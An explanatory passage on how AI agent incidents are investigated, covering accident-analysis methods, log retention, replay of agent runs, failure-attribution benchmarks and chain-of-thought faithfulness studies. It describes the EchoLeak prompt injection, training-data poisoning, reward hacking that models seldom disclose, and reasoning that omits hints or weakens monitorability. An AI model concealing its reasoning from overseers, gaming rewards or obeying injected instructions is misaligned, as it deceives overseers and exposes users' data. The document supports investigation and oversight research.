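CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the investigation method that goes with STAMP. Leveson described it in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. The NTSB did not use CAST in Tempe, but its findings provide most of what a CAST analysis needs. That analysis would run roughly as follows.

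1. Define the system, the hazard and the constraint that should have held. The hazard is a test car on course to hit someone, and the constraint is that the software or a person must always respond in time.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back. Here it runs from Arizona and the federal road safety agency through Uber's managers and supervisors to the operator, the software and the car.
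3. List the events just before the loss, as a source of questions and not as an explanation.
4. Examine the physical equipment. The brakes worked, but Volvo's emergency system was off.
5. Move up the structure level by level, asking how each level allowed the poor control below it.
6. Look at communication and coordination between the levels. Uber's trainers allowed for people crossing mid-block, and its software did not.
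7. Look for changes that weakened control over time, such as the loss of the second operator.
8. Write recommendations for every level.

Most of the work is in step 5. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the analyst should record each component's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the circumstances that explain them, and the flaws in its process model. The operator was responsible for watching the road, but she watched a programme instead. She was alone, the software gave no early warning, her supervisors were unlikely to check the video, and after 73 trips she probably believed the car would cope. The supervisors were responsible for enforcing the phone rule. They usually opened the footage only after someone reported a possible violation, so they could easily take a lack of reports as a sign that operators were following the rule.

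This doesn't excuse the operator, but it suggests that another person in her position might have done the same, which matters more for prevention. There is still little evidence that CAST prevents more accidents than other methods, and Leveson writes that scientific comparisons of the new tools with the traditional ones are only beginning. An analysis that finds weaknesses at every level also doesn't establish which to fix first.

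### Root cause analysis in medicine

Hospitals around the world investigate serious errors by root cause analysis, a loose family of techniques taken from industries such as aviation. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which the method failed. A surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the room and that staff had not double-checked. The hospital wrote a new protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility to choose the right lens, trained its staff and put up a poster about double-checking. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient, and this time the surgeon had picked it.

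The hospital had responded to a design problem with reminders, which Peerally and colleagues consider typical. They attribute the weakness partly to the name "root cause analysis", which implies that there is one root to find, and partly to the investigators' position. Local staff usually run the investigation without professional training in accident investigation, and have 60 days to finish in the UK or 45 in the US. They have to go on working with the people they interview, so they may stop at a cause that suits everyone. They can't fix some other causes, because a single hospital can't make a manufacturer redesign its equipment. Hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the recommended actions.

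Weak remedies, such as writing another procedure, may not make the next accident less likely. Reason (1997) suggests that they persist because people are less anxious when they can see that someone has done something.

Peerally and colleagues want professional investigators, more involvement from patients and families, and a clear division between the bodies that learn from errors and those that judge them. They also recommend analysing many incidents together, since a fault in a product may show up only when incidents from several hospitals are compared. They want hospitals to share a database of remedies with evidence of how well each worked, and to look for hazards before anyone is hurt, as other industries do.

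*Trolling the RCA* (2017), a reply to these critics from the consultancy Patient Safety Solutions, argues that root cause analysis "is not dead". The health agency's primer, *Root Cause Analysis*, agrees that few data show that the method works, but reports the view that much of the trouble lies in how hospitals use the results. The lens case supports both sides, since even with the facts it had, the hospital could have chosen a stronger remedy, such as a rule that only one lens may enter the room.

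### Hindsight bias

Peerally and colleagues also say that hindsight bias skews these investigations. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in 1975. He gave people a short account of a war between British and Gurkha forces in 1814 and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while people he told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Other groups, whom he told that a different outcome had occurred, gave that outcome a higher probability instead. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias remained.

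The severity of an outcome also affects how people judge the conduct that led to it. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 real cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. When the harm changed from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. The anaesthetists were judging their own field, so expertise does not seem to protect much against this effect.

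The Tempe crash shows how hard it is to rule out hindsight bias. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the sequence of events "was predictable except for the exact time and place". He may be right, but he wrote that after studying the crash for months. What Uber knew before the crash is better evidence. It had dismissed or retrained 18 operators for using their phones, and it was training operators to deal with people who crossed mid-block. Those facts would have pointed to a risk even if the woman had crossed safely.

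Investigators of AI systems could use a stronger safeguard, because a transcript is easy to cut off at a chosen step. In the invented case of the agent that found a security flaw while speeding up a program, they could mix the transcript up to step 41 with transcripts of ordinary runs and ask reviewers which ones worried them. If the reviewers could not pick out the agent's transcript, it would be unfair to say that a supervisor should have noticed a problem.

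### What carries over to AI

An AI investigator's largest advantage is being able to run the same system again. Nobody could rerun the Tempe crash, so Volvo had to guess at 20 versions of the woman's walk, and a police officer had to stand in for her. Investigators can copy an agent exactly if someone has saved its files, tools and instructions. Its surroundings may still differ, because websites change and other people or agents may have been part of the original events.

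When investigators find a crack in one aircraft, they have to ask whether others of the same type are likely to have it, since each has different wear and repairs. Every copy of an AI model has the same weights and therefore the same tendencies. One investigation can cover all the copies, but a dangerous tendency is also present in every copy from the first day. Uber's Volvos all ran the same software, and the company stopped road testing in every city the day after the crash.

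AI investigators have nothing like the physics used in crash investigations. The NTSB could calculate from speed and friction how long the car needed to stop, and anyone can check the calculation. There is no agreed law for predicting what an agent would have done if its instructions had contained one more sentence, so investigators can only find out by trying it, and the result may not hold for a slightly different sentence. The Tempe crash was also easier to explain because engineers had written the rules about discarded positions and the one-second pause, and could explain them. The investigation was least able to explain the choice of label, and nearly everything of interest in a language model is more like that choice than like the written rules.

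This also limits how far Leveson's account of software applies. Uber's engineers intended the one-second pause, but nobody at the company in the invented case intended its agent to write an attack, and the model's developers may not have either. STAMP can still be used here, because the analyst looks for a broken constraint, and a constraint can be broken without any part failing. The constraint might be that no agent produces a working attack on the company's product without a person's approval. The analyst would then ask who was supposed to enforce it, what they believed the agent would do overnight, and what feedback could have corrected that belief.

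A second gap is in standards of conduct. The NTSB compared the operator with an attentive driver, and it could use traffic law and research on drivers' eye movements to establish what such a driver does. No comparable agreement exists on what a careful agent should do when a file it is testing crashes the program. Until one does, investigators can often establish that an agent's choice led to a hazardous discovery, but not whether the choice was a mistake.

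## How is the sequence of an agent's actions reconstructed?

To rerun an agent from a chosen step, an investigator needs its transcript, the exact version of the model, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the settings that control how software picks each word, and a copy of the agent's files as they stood at that step. The transcript has to include the tools' full output and a timestamp for each event. Companies mostly decide what to save before they know anyone will investigate, and those decisions limit what an investigation can find.

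### What to keep

At each step, a good transcript records the model's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action that followed and the result (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). A log is much less useful if it records what the agent wrote but not what it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete records and asked an AI model to find the step where each run went wrong. The model found the right step in 30% of cases with the full record, 19% without the text that each part of the system had received, and 17% without that text, the task or the system's design.

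A log can show that a run failed without showing where the failure began. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) simulated 216 faulty runs in which one component picked the wrong record and another updated that record several steps later. Five AI models then read the logs. When Zhu and Pu kept only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a common logging standard, the models almost always detected the failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. They usually named the visible symptom instead. With full logs, the two best models found the origin 97% of the time and the worst 34%. The crucial field was the one that identified which record the component had picked. Zhu and Pu designed the faults so that little else could identify the origin, so it may be easier to find in ordinary logs that lack this field.

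They also made pairs of identical logs for faults with different origins, so the only right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When these logs were otherwise detailed, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Investigators who use a model to read logs can't take a confident answer as a sign that the log has enough evidence to support it.

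The records investigators need also depend on the suspected cause. Ezell and colleagues list the evidence that would reveal each of their three kinds of cause. For system factors, investigators need the system prompt, the logs of the scaffolding and a list of recent changes to the model. For contextual factors, they need the user's requests, the web pages and other material the agent read, and the version, permissions and state of each tool. Cognitive errors leave traces only in the model's reasoning, answers and actions. Settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, mainly help investigators rerun the agent.

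Outsiders lacked most of this evidence for EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending the user an email with hidden instructions. Public information shows that Copilot's filters missed the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The model's logged reasoning might have shown which happened.

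Many of these records don't last. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some customers to store nothing. Thirty days is a short time for tracing a hazardous discovery, because people may not recognise a result as hazardous until someone uses it. Even recent records may be incomplete or altered, which was a problem in the attack on Hugging Face.

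### What investigators can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what investigators can access. White-box investigators have the model's weights and training data, grey-box investigators have the logs and settings of the system around the model, and black-box investigators see only inputs and outputs. The table applies this scheme to their invented case of a financial agent that steered clients towards a fraudulent product.

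| Access | Typical investigator | What they can preserve | What they can test | Finding in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's developer | Weights, saved checkpoints, training data | Links to training examples, changes in the weights, activations | The steering goes back to poisoned training examples (high confidence) |
| Grey-box | A company that rents the model | Prompts, logs, tool records, stored documents | Reruns of the parts it controls | A corrupted document does not reproduce the steering by itself (medium confidence) |
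| Black-box | A regulator | Inputs, outputs, the reported version | New inputs, or a substitute model that imitates the original | The steering is systematic, but its source is unclear (low confidence) |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose these confidence levels for a case they made up, and warn that white-box methods give indications, not automatic proof. In a real case, an investigator may have only partial access, such as the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt.

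They also rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly each disappears, as a guide to what to collect first. Activations in the chip's memory disappear first, followed by the full text that the model received and the messages between the agent and its tools. Weights and training data last longest. The developer usually keeps the lasting evidence, while the company that first suffers harm can capture the short-lived evidence only if it was already logging.

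An outside investigator may not know which model to examine, because a provider can update or retire a model without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a behaviour to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. Without one, a regulator who tests today's version has to assume that the same version caused the harm.

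### Why reruns differ

Even when someone has saved everything on the list, a rerun may not match the original. One reason is that the software picks tokens randomly. Investigators can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that even then, hosted models can give different answers to the same request.

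The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that the main cause is changes in batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on that token.

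*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, affects only the random choice of tokens, so fixing it doesn't solve this problem. Engineers can instead make the calculation independent of batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab did this for a small open model and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. An investigator who holds the weights could do the same. The reruns would then match one another, but they might not match the original run, because nobody recorded its batches.

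The agent's environment can also make a restored run differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this using a fixed script instead of a language model, with simulated tools that sometimes failed at random. They saved the environment at 24 points, restored it from each one and compared the restored runs with the original. The saved copies were identical byte for byte, yet the restored runs differed from the original at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when they failed 20% of the time. The copies had left out the current position in the random sequence that determined when tools failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every restored run matched the original.

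In this test, five restored copies agreed with one another at all 24 points even while they disagreed with the original, so investigators can't treat agreement among reruns as evidence of accuracy. The final grade never changed, so comparing outcomes would not have revealed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unedited original. They did not measure whether such small differences change how a model behaves.

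Investigators usually replay a run from a chosen point rather than try to reproduce all of it exactly. They keep the recorded steps up to that point, restore the environment, generate many continuations and count how often each outcome follows. In counterfactual replay, they also change one thing at that point, such as an action, a tool's reply or a line of the history. The transcript and the environment must still match after the change. If investigators delete an error from the transcript but leave the damage it did to the files, the agent starts from a situation that could never have arisen.

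Investigators also need substitutes for tools that act on the outside world, because they can't send a payment or attack a company's server again just to see what happens. They can replay the original replies until the agent makes a new request, but then a simulated tool has to generate the response.

### Finding the decisive step

Researchers call the search for the step that caused a failure "failure attribution". Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, gave it a formal definition. Let τ be the run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from replacing a mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, with all earlier steps unchanged. The mistake at step *t* is a decisive error if

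Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

The decisive step is the smallest *t* for which this holds. Most of this research concerns agents that fail at ordinary tasks. For a hazardous discovery, an investigator would set Z to 1 whenever the hazardous result appears, even if the agent did its assigned task well.

Under this definition, researchers can disagree about the steps after *t*. Zhang and colleagues assume that those steps are also correct, but a real agent may make further mistakes. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact at step 3 and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 9, Zhang and colleagues' rule selects step 3 and Chen and colleagues' rule selects step 9. Both steps are useful to an investigator who wants to prevent a repeat.

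Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures of 127 systems, most of them teams of agents answering questions that required web searches or work with files. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. GPT-4o was then given the same task. Its best accuracy at naming the agent was 53.5%, when it saw the whole log at once. It named the step most accurately when it read the log one step at a time, but was right just 14.2% of the time, compared with an average of about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell almost to zero.

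Better records have since helped. With the full records that Chen and colleagues collected, average accuracy was 65.9% for identifying the responsible component and 30.3% for identifying the step. Letting the investigating model rerun the system to check its diagnosis raised step accuracy to 33.3%. Newer models have not clearly improved on these results. The five models that Zhu and Pu tested on 218 of the same runs, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, named the right step only 10% to 24% of the time. Zhu and Pu had cut long requests to 3,000 characters, which may explain part of the shortfall.

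Some higher scores come from shortcuts. The benchmark Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting one error into a successful run, so the cause of each failure is known. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one group of runs the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning as the cause was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the benchmark's labels learned to rely on this pattern. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, the models' accuracy fell by up to 99 percentage points.

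Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service runs in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Always choosing the last step as the point of failure matched the label 67% to 96% of the time, because most of these agents had given up and by convention the label went to the point where they stopped. Only 66 of 596 failures contained an action that demonstrably put the goal out of reach, and on those, choosing the last step did little better than chance. Most of the failures therefore had no decisive step in the strict sense, which is obscured when a benchmark requires one answer per failure.

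### Scoring a diagnosis by replay

A benchmark can avoid disputed labels by checking whether a diagnosis works. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), small AI models called "workers" did office tasks for a simulated online shop, such as refunding late deliveries or recalling faulty products. The simulation has no randomness of its own, so the researchers could restore any earlier state by repeating the recorded actions and checking every reply. Each diagnosis went through four stages.

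1. A second model read the whole failed run. It knew that the run had failed, but not why.
2. It named one step and one replacement action. It could not leave the worker a message, because the researchers discarded or shortened any free text.
3. They restored the shop to the moment before that step, carried out the new action and let the worker finish alone, five times.
4. They did the same five times with the worker's original action, as a placebo.

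The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one. The subtraction matters because a worker sometimes succeeds just by trying again. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, the worker succeeded 27.7% of the time.

The researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. They chose failures that recurred reliably, meaning that the worker had failed at least two of three attempts at the task and succeeded in no more than one of five unchanged replays from an early point.

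| Model | Causal repair (percentage points) | 95% interval | Failures repaired in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.3 | 40 to 63 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.4 | 38 to 59 | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.4 | 37 to 60 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 35 to 59 | 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 35 to 55 | 18 |
| GLM 5.3 | 45.2 | 36 to 55 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.9 | 33 to 53 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.9 | 32 to 54 | 21 |
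| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.3 | 31 to 53 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38.4 | 28 to 48 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 26 to 47 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 26 to 47 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 22 to 43 | 14 |

The models' ranking means little, because none of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4 when the researchers raised its setting. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the failures a second time, it chose the same step for only 74% of them, so a single diagnosis is less dependable than the average suggests. The shortcut of changing the last step didn't work well. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 when it had to do this.

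In one of the failures, a worker had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the automatic check found fault only with its email to the customer, at step 43 of 44. Nine models rewrote the email, and with each of their versions the worker succeeded in four or five of five runs, compared with one of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The worker then failed all five times, but it succeeded in three of five when the researchers replayed that step unchanged. Those three successes suggest that the bad email was partly due to chance, because the worker often wrote a better one when it started one step earlier.

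The step where a repair succeeds isn't necessarily where the failure began. If a worker skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, a model can repair the run at either step. Canale and Soulis accept both repairs, which suits an operator who wants a working system but may not satisfy an investigator who wants to know why the worker didn't read the policy.

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could catch the mistakes as they happened. Five supervisor models watched 87 runs, 62 of which were heading for failure. They saw each irreversible action before the worker took it and could replace one action per run. With 5 points deducted per intervention, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 29.1, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 27.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 21.7, GPT-6 Luna 19.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol 18.1. On the failing runs, without the deduction, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 as a supervisor and 45.2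 when it diagnosed the same runs afterwards. As a supervisor, it tended to intervene early by making the worker read something, which left the worker time to repeat its mistake. For the three other models tested in both roles, the difference was too small to be clear. But GPT-6.1 Sol's result is a reason not to assume that a supervisor should have seen what an investigator later finds.

The benchmark covers one simulated business, and 41 of its 62 failures came from a single worker model. Its requirement that failures be repeatable is a bigger limitation for tracing hazardous discoveries. When Canale and Soulis tried a stronger worker, 210 attempts produced only three repeatable failures, and none recurred often enough in replay to use. A hazardous discovery may be just as rare. If replaying from a given step leads to it one time in a hundred, investigators need about 300 replays for a 95%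 chance of seeing it at least once.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent is preparing a customer's order and fails after 20 steps. Investigators suspect step 7, where it opened last year's price list. They restore its files to that moment, have it open the current list instead, and let it continue. They do this ten times, and the agent succeeds in 8 runs. They also do ten runs with step 7 unchanged, and it succeeds in 1.

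The estimated effect is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, or 70 percentage points. If the change had no effect, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about 0.3% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation. The size of the effect is much less certain because there were only ten runs on each side, and a 95% interval extends from about 27 to 87 points.

This makes step 7 a cause of the failure, but it may not be the decisive step, which is the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure. To find out, the investigators have to test steps 1 to 6, which takes another 120 runs at 20 runs per step. They also have to decide what the correct action would have been at each step, and a poor choice could make an important step look harmless.

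*CausalFlow* (2026) deals with this by having a language model propose several corrections for each step. It counts a step as responsible if any correction leads to success. This rule can wrongly blame a step when the agent sometimes succeeds anyway. In this example, where an unchanged run succeeds one time in ten, five useless corrections would produce at least one success 41% of the time. A placebo like the one in *ReplayRCA* protects against this error.

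Another approach, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), doesn't require choosing a correction. It has the same model decide a step again many times and measures how much the outcome changes. But restarting at step 2 also makes the agent decide step 7 again, so step 2 can seem important when it isn't. Shah therefore picks the latest step where deciding again still clearly helps. This is the agent's last good chance to avoid the failure, which may come well after its first mistake.

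### When either of two errors is enough

Changing one step at a time does not work when a run contains two errors and either alone would make it fail. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Suppose the agent opens the old price list at step 7 and enters the wrong delivery address at step 12, and either error ruins the order. Suppose also that a misleading form makes the agent repeat the address error every time. The replays might then have the following results.

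| Correction | Successes in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Step 7 only | 0 |
| Step 12 only | 0 |
| Both steps | 9 |

Correcting either error alone has no effect, so neither is decisive under the formal test, even though together they explain the failure. Investigators who tried only one correction at a time might wrongly conclude that neither step mattered.

The result also depends on how reliably the agent repeats its errors. If it entered the wrong address only half the time, correcting step 7 would rescue nearly half the runs, because the agent would often get the address right when it tried again. Correcting step 12 would still rescue none, because the agent would already have used the old price list. Step 7 would then look like the only cause of the failure, although the wrong address alone would also have ruined the original order.

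The opposite problem arises when a failure requires both errors. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so each seems fully responsible, and the two effects add up to twice the true total. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It considers every order in which the errors could be added to a clean run and averages how much each error raises the chance of failure when it is added. In a simulated run where two errors were jointly necessary, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing to an irrelevant third step. The total was 0.909, and the true value was 0.91. Shah checked the method's accuracy only on small simulated cases like this one.

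The Shapley value also gives sensible shares for the overdetermined order. Whichever error comes first raises the chance of failure from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each receives one half on average. But two jointly necessary errors also receive one half each, even though fixing either one would prevent the failure, while errors that are each sufficient must both be fixed. Investigators should therefore report the result for every combination they tried, not just the shares.

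Investigators can rarely try every combination of steps. A run of 20 steps has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, so they have to choose pairs they already suspect. Five of the 62 failures in *ReplayRCA* persisted after every model's correction. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, but they allowed only one replacement per run, so they could not check whether two corrections would have worked.

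## Can the model's written reasoning show why it acted?

Replaying a run can show that a step mattered, but not why the agent took it. Investigators can look for the reason in the chain of thought, which the model wrote just before it acted. Suppose the agent in the invented case, which found a security flaw while speeding up a program, wrote after the crash at step 41, "An outsider might be able to exploit this, which matters more than speed." An investigator can read that line in seconds, without access to the model's weights, and get a specific hypothesis to test.

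The line may still not give the real reason. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a request to an answer. The request can shape the chain of thought, which then shapes the answer. The request can also shape the answer directly, because it is still part of the model's input when the model writes the answer. In that case, the reasoning may be plausible but have no effect on the answer. The text can look the same in both cases, so finding out whether a model used its reasoning requires changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

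Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard. The text must identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how those factors worked together, though it doesn't have to include every computation. A faithful chain of thought can still contain bad reasoning, because the model may have relied on a mistake. A poor argument in a transcript therefore isn't by itself a sign of concealment.

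### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a cause for the model's answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, note its answer, and ask again with a hint that points to a different option. The hint may be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or it may be an answer placed in the question's metadata or in what looks like leaked grading code. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

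The best-known version is Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer in Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so an investigator shouldn't assume that a more detailed explanation is more faithful. Anthropic's researchers also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. When training taught models to exploit the hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This figure is the most worrying one for tracing hazardous discoveries, because it suggests that an agent may use a trick it learned in training without mentioning it in its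 reasoning.

Young repeated the test on 12 newer and older models whose weights anyone can download, in 41,832 runs. The models' rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that made an answer look like one the model had already given. An investigator therefore can't assume that a faithfulness rate measured for one model, or one type of influence, applies to another.

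Many of these models write their thinking separately from the answer they give the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched both texts for words connected with that hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

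In the 819 cases where OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint, the words appeared in its thinking 93% of the time but never in its answers. An investigator with only the answers would miss most of the evidence.

A word search is a crude test, though. Words such as "professor" or "expert" appeared in nearly 98% of the cases where a model followed the hint about the professor. But when an AI judge read the reasoning in almost the same set of cases for *Lie to Me*, it counted the hint as acknowledged in only 53.9%. A model can mention the professor and then argue for the professor's option as if it had worked out the answer alone. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so all these percentages are rough.

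Models may also be more likely to acknowledge harmful hints than helpful ones. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave similarly, one that finds a useful tip in a company's files might use it without mentioning it, even though an investigator would need to know about it.

A chain of thought can be unfaithful even when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in ordinary use. If a model answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a coherent argument each time, at least one argument can't be the real basis for its answer. Models that reason at length before answering did better on this test but still weren't entirely faithful.

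### When the model has to write things down

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied to these findings by arguing that the hints were too easy to use. A model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything, so there is little reason to expect its reasoning to mention the hint. Planning sabotage or working out an attack is much harder, and a model that needs to write to do it will leave traces in its written reasoning.

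In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR's researchers gave three models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues were hard to decode. In one, an email says that the answer is four more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. The researchers first checked which clues each model could decode without writing out its reasoning. In 21,272 runs with clues the model could not decode this way, they found only three in which it plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

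This result depends on a looser definition of faithfulness. In an example from METR's researchers, a model claims it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then does the rest of the clue's sum. They count this as faithful because the calculation is there, even though the model lied about its source. When they required models to admit using the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on hard clues. So a chain of thought seems to be better evidence of what a model worked out than of where it got the idea. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests to omissions, which make an account incomplete but don't make the rest of it false.

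An investigator may be able to tell what a model did even if its written reasoning doesn't fully disclose it. METR's researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the problems and the chains of thought, but not the clues, and asked it whether the model had solved each problem honestly. It correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't. However, without special instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so the researchers had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use them. They acknowledge that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

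The attack on HAWK took 60 hours of mathematics and experiments, so the agents probably couldn't have found it without writing most of it down. But the choice at step 41 to look into a crash may have taken no more thought than picking option A, so an investigator should trust the stated reason for it less. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds that a model may also use unwritten reasoning even when it needs its written steps.

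Fewer tasks now also require a model to write out its reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pre-training and some design changes improve what models can do without a chain of thought. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. They call these imperfect measures, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

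### Resampling a sentence

Hint tests give a rate for a model, or at best a verdict on one response. As *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out, they don't show what each step of the reasoning contributed. Resampling does. It is the same idea as replaying an agent from a chosen step, applied to a single sentence:

1. Choose a sentence in the recorded chain of thought and cut the text just before it.
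2. Put the sentence back and let the model continue, 100 times.
3. Leave the sentence out and let the model write something else and continue, until there are 100 continuations. Discard any that start with a sentence of much the same meaning.
4. Classify how each continuation ends, and compare the two batches.

Suppose 60 of the 100 continuations with the sentence end in the harmful act, and 20 of the 100 without it. The estimated effect is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, or 40 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by luck, is

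√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 0.063.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 28 to 52 points, so luck is a very poor explanation for the difference. With the same proportions but only ten continuations in each batch, the interval would run from about zero to around 80 points, and the investigator would have learned little.

The sentence tripled the chance of the harmful action, so it counts as a cause. But the model still took that action one time in five without the sentence, so the other causes came from earlier in the text or from the request.

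### Which sentences matter

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this method to find out what kinds of sentence steer a model's reasoning. Many problems have more than two possible answers, so they compared whole distributions of answers. If *S* is the original sentence, *T* the one the model writes in its place, *A* the final answer with *S* and *A′* the final answer with *T*, then

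importance(*S*) = D_KL[ p(*A′* | *T* ≉ *S*) ‖ p(*A*) ].

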